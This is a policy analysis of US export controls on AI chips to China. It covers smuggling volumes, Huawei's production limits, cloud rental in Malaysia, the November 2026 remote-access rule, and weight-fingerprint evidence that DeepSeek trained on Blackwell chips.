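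One way to compare these shares is to ask how long normal growth would take to supply the same amount. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If leakage multiplies a country's computing power by *r*, it is worth

*t* = 12 × ln(*r*) ÷ ln(3.3) months of growth

For the world, a 3 per cent share gives *r* = 1 ÷ 0.97, equivalent to about nine days of capacity growth. For China, a one-third share gives *r* = 1.5, or about four months. China's capacity may well grow more slowly than the world's, and the smuggled chips would then be equivalent to more than four months of growth.

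In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), the research firm Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It estimated that in 2027 the American total would be 6 times as large under looser enforcement, and 12 times as large if Washington stopped smuggling, closed off remote access and ended H200 licences. Assuming the American total is the same in both cases, the stricter measures would halve Chinese firms' computing power, a loss equivalent to about seven months by the formula above. Half is plausible, because rented and smuggled chips already supplied 52 per cent of ChinaTalk's total for 2025.

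People disagree about how much seven months matters. According to Rhodium Group, one camp, which includes the American AI company Anthropic, believes AI may soon help build its own successors, so even a short lead could become decisive. The other, which includes Jensen Huang, expects AI to develop more gradually and worries that controls push China to make its own chips and stop depending on American ones. Neither side's case depends much on how many chips are smuggled. A leak worth four months is serious if the first camp is right, but if the second is right, even perfect enforcement would achieve little and could be harmful.

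Controls seem to have kept China from building the very largest AI data centres. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, has one of China's largest at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to put its capacity at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives its current capacity as 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. By Epoch AI's median estimate, all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 would provide a little over half of Colossus 2's capacity.

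However, the same smuggled chips equal eight Horingers, and training a leading Chinese model takes far less than Colossus. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimates that the final training runs of several 2026 models each needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two or three months. Even 3,000 Blackwells are about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. The shortage probably hurts more in the many experiments before a final run and in serving millions of users afterwards.

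Legal sales could easily matter more than smuggling. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That would be more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Actual sales seem to have been far lower, partly because Beijing restricted imports.

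### What Huawei can supply

If China could get equally good chips elsewhere, American controls would mostly hurt American companies. US export regulations have a three-part test for this foreign availability: the foreign product must be of comparable quality, the restricted country must be able to get it, and there must be enough of it to make the control ineffective. The main alternative supplier is now in China itself, whereas in the 1990s it was in an allied country.

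Huawei's chips are usable but have serious weaknesses. Chinese chips rely on software that is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI, which expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training while they can get them. Huawei's hardware also uses more electricity than Nvidia's. Horinger's AI equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a GB200 rack with 72 Blackwell chips needs about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. China has plenty of electricity, so this is more of an expense than a barrier.

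Huawei's bigger problem is quantity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the speed of each company's chips by the number produced and found that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They don't expect it to catch up by 2030.

One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. By then Nvidia should also get about nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. This memory is smuggled too, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply in 2028, the computing power it produced would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

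In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). A year later Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The delay makes Huawei unlikely to be a large supplier to Russia or Iran for now.

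There are signs that developers can train large models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. The independent evidence is at least consistent with Meituan's claim, because Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the weights Meituan published.

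How far foreign availability undermines the controls again depends on their aim. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese factories had supplied about 900,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A military laboratory that wants 16 H100s could almost certainly get as much computing power from Chinese chips if it were willing to rewrite its software. Chinese chips can therefore largely meet the needs of small military jobs without any smuggling, but Huawei can't make up for Nvidia's absence in China's total computing power. Rhodium Group thinks this could change by 2030. Under strict enforcement, the American lead would be 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 5-fold if it grows fast.

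### Skills and organisation

Some political scientists think access to hardware is the wrong focus. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether an armed force adopts an innovation depends on its cost and how much the force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies mastered them, and the early leaders kept their advantage for decades. When an innovation costs little but requires new ways of working, a rich but rigid army can fall behind a poorer one willing to experiment.

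Small batches of AI chips are cheap by military standards. Forty-eight chips at $50,000 each cost $2.4 million, much less than a fighter aircraft. On Horowitz's theory, the Chinese army's main difficulty would then be the organisational work of collecting usable data, training officers and deciding which tasks to hand over to AI. The open tenders fit this theory. Most are for small projects of three to six months, as you would expect from an army that is still experimenting, though secret projects may be quite different.

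Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry. He argues that the United States overtook Britain before the First World War more by spreading the most important machines through its economy, with the help of many ordinary engineers, than by inventing them. Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. If he is right, holding back the best Chinese laboratories by a few months may matter less than how many factories, hospitals and offices use AI well.

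Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of hardware constraints and partly because of government policy. So the controls may have encouraged them to work on the kind of progress Ding thinks is most important.

Chips still matter under this theory. Once an engineer had learned to build a better machine tool, others could copy it with local materials, whereas every use of an AI model takes up time on a chip. A country that wants AI in every office needs a great many chips, so a limit on total computing power could slow the spread of AI as well as its invention. Ding's historical cases also played out over decades. If AI systems soon do much of the work of skilled engineers, a shortage of engineers will hold countries back less and a shortage of chips more.

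### Renting chips in Malaysia and Singapore

A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China. It can sign a contract, often through a subsidiary in Singapore, with a cloud company that owns servers in Malaysia. The customer's engineers get accounts on the machines, upload their data and programs, and download the trained model. If there is too much data to send conveniently, people can carry it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with 15 hard drives each and trained AI models there on rented Nvidia servers.

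Renting chips remotely was generally lawful until November 2026 because BIS didn't treat remote computing as an export. The customer couldn't be on a sanctions list, and the work couldn't be for a prohibited purpose. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) pointed out this gap seven months after the first chip controls. It advised against cutting off all of China as infeasible and possibly harmful, and suggested considering controls on particular users and uses instead.

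Rental has since become the largest source of computing power for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimated that they rented about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. The 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance in Malaysia, which reportedly cost over $2.5 billion, would alone have more computing power than Huawei's site at Horinger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" around the limits on chip shipments.

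In July 2026 the US government said that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to Ferreira (2026) in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August officials were reviewing how Chinese firms legally rented chips abroad.

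The lawful owner of a rented chip keeps it, so an inspector counting the servers would find nothing missing. But the owner may know very little about what the machines are doing. Customers often rent whole servers and install their own software. The operator can see who pays, how many chips are running and how much data goes in and out, but normally can't see the code. Nvidia's accelerators since the H100 can also encrypt a customer's work so that the operator can't read it, which is useful to banks and hospitals with private data.

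The paying customer may also be a middleman. Gupta and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that two blacklisted Chinese companies, iFlytek and SenseTime, used A100s through the cloud company AI-Galaxy. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed as suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Nvidia is one step further from the user than the cloud company is, and it generally learns how its chips are used only if somebody tells it.

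### What limits on renting would reach

The November 2026 rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipments, according to BIS (2026). The table compares the rule's limit of 12 million TPP with some known or estimated amounts of computing power, treating each as if a Chinese customer had rented it from one data centre. It assumes 36,000 TPP per Blackwell chip.

| Amount of computing power | Chips | Share of the limit |
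|---|---|---|
| Military request for password cracking | 32 A100s | 1% |
| Military laboratory's request | 16 H100s | 2% |
| Training MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 Blackwells | 150–180% |
| Training Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 Blackwells | 600–900% |
| ByteDance's chips in Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwells | 10,800% |

The threshold is low enough to cover the training of a leading model. A customer trying to stay under it by renting a few hundred chips from each of several operators would have to connect those sites to train one model, and BIS counts linked sites together. But small military jobs fall far below the threshold, so BIS would have to rely on its older rules about military users, which work only if the cloud company knows who the user is. The rule therefore serves the second aim much better than the first.

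The rule also works indirectly, by threatening operators' future supply of hardware. Existing data centres that keep serving Chinese companies above the limit without a licence will "face future export restrictions", according to the text quoted by Morrison Foerster. This is a serious threat to an operator that hopes to buy the next generation of chips, but much less so to one that plans to run its current machines until they wear out. Washington can also put pressure on host countries. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that the Commerce Department may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence rules.

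Congress could give BIS clearer authority over chip rentals. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins. The bill still needs approval from the Senate and the president, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

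Chinese companies seem to have expected tighter rules. A few days before BIS announced them, Reuters reported that some were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). The report relied on three unnamed people, but it seems plausible because reserving capacity early would be sensible and Chinese companies had stockpiled chips before earlier restrictions.

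One argument for allowing some rental is that a cloud company can close a customer's account, whereas nobody can take back a smuggled server. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, the American government directs Chinese customers to the big American cloud companies, which it could supervise more easily than small operators in South-East Asia. In that scenario the American lead in computing power shrinks from 7-fold in 2027 to between 3-fold and 5-fold by 2030. The United States would gain more influence over how Chinese companies use its chips, but it would also be letting those companies use more of them.

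### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

In the best-known claim about a particular model, The Information reported in December 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. According to the report, smugglers first installed the servers in data centres outside China, where suppliers could inspect them, then took them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and that the story seemed far-fetched, but that it followed up every tip. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have responded publicly.

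The dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case make the story seem less far-fetched. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a new model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official didn't say how the government got this information.

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs published evidence from the models themselves. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. The chip generates them in parallel, so their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores it has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original ones. The researchers recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and layouts for one that would reproduce them.

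DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in April 2026, matched a chip with 148 cores, as in the B200 and B300. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the 152 cores of the GB200 and GB300. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model matched the older Hopper generation, which agrees with what the company had said. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The weakest of the main matches was 49 standard deviations from chance, while the best accidental match in such a large search should reach about 8. For V4-Flash, the researchers also reproduced the match on a real Blackwell chip and ruled out the one alternative they had identified, specially configured AMD hardware.

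This is strong evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips to create its models' starting values. It would be odd to then train the models on other chips, though the method can't rule that out. But the fingerprint is the same wherever the chip is, so it can't show that anyone smuggled the chip. By the same estimate, V4-Pro needed about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, a number DeepSeek could have rented in Malaysia.

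Nvidia usually sells GB200s in full racks, which are harder to smuggle than single servers, but Bloomberg's report of Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre suggests that smugglers can overcome such difficulties. Rental records from cloud companies, or serial numbers from a site in Inner Mongolia, could show whether DeepSeek used smuggled or rented chips. If it rented them before November 2026, it may not have broken any American rule, but it would have ended up with the same model as if it had used smuggled ones.
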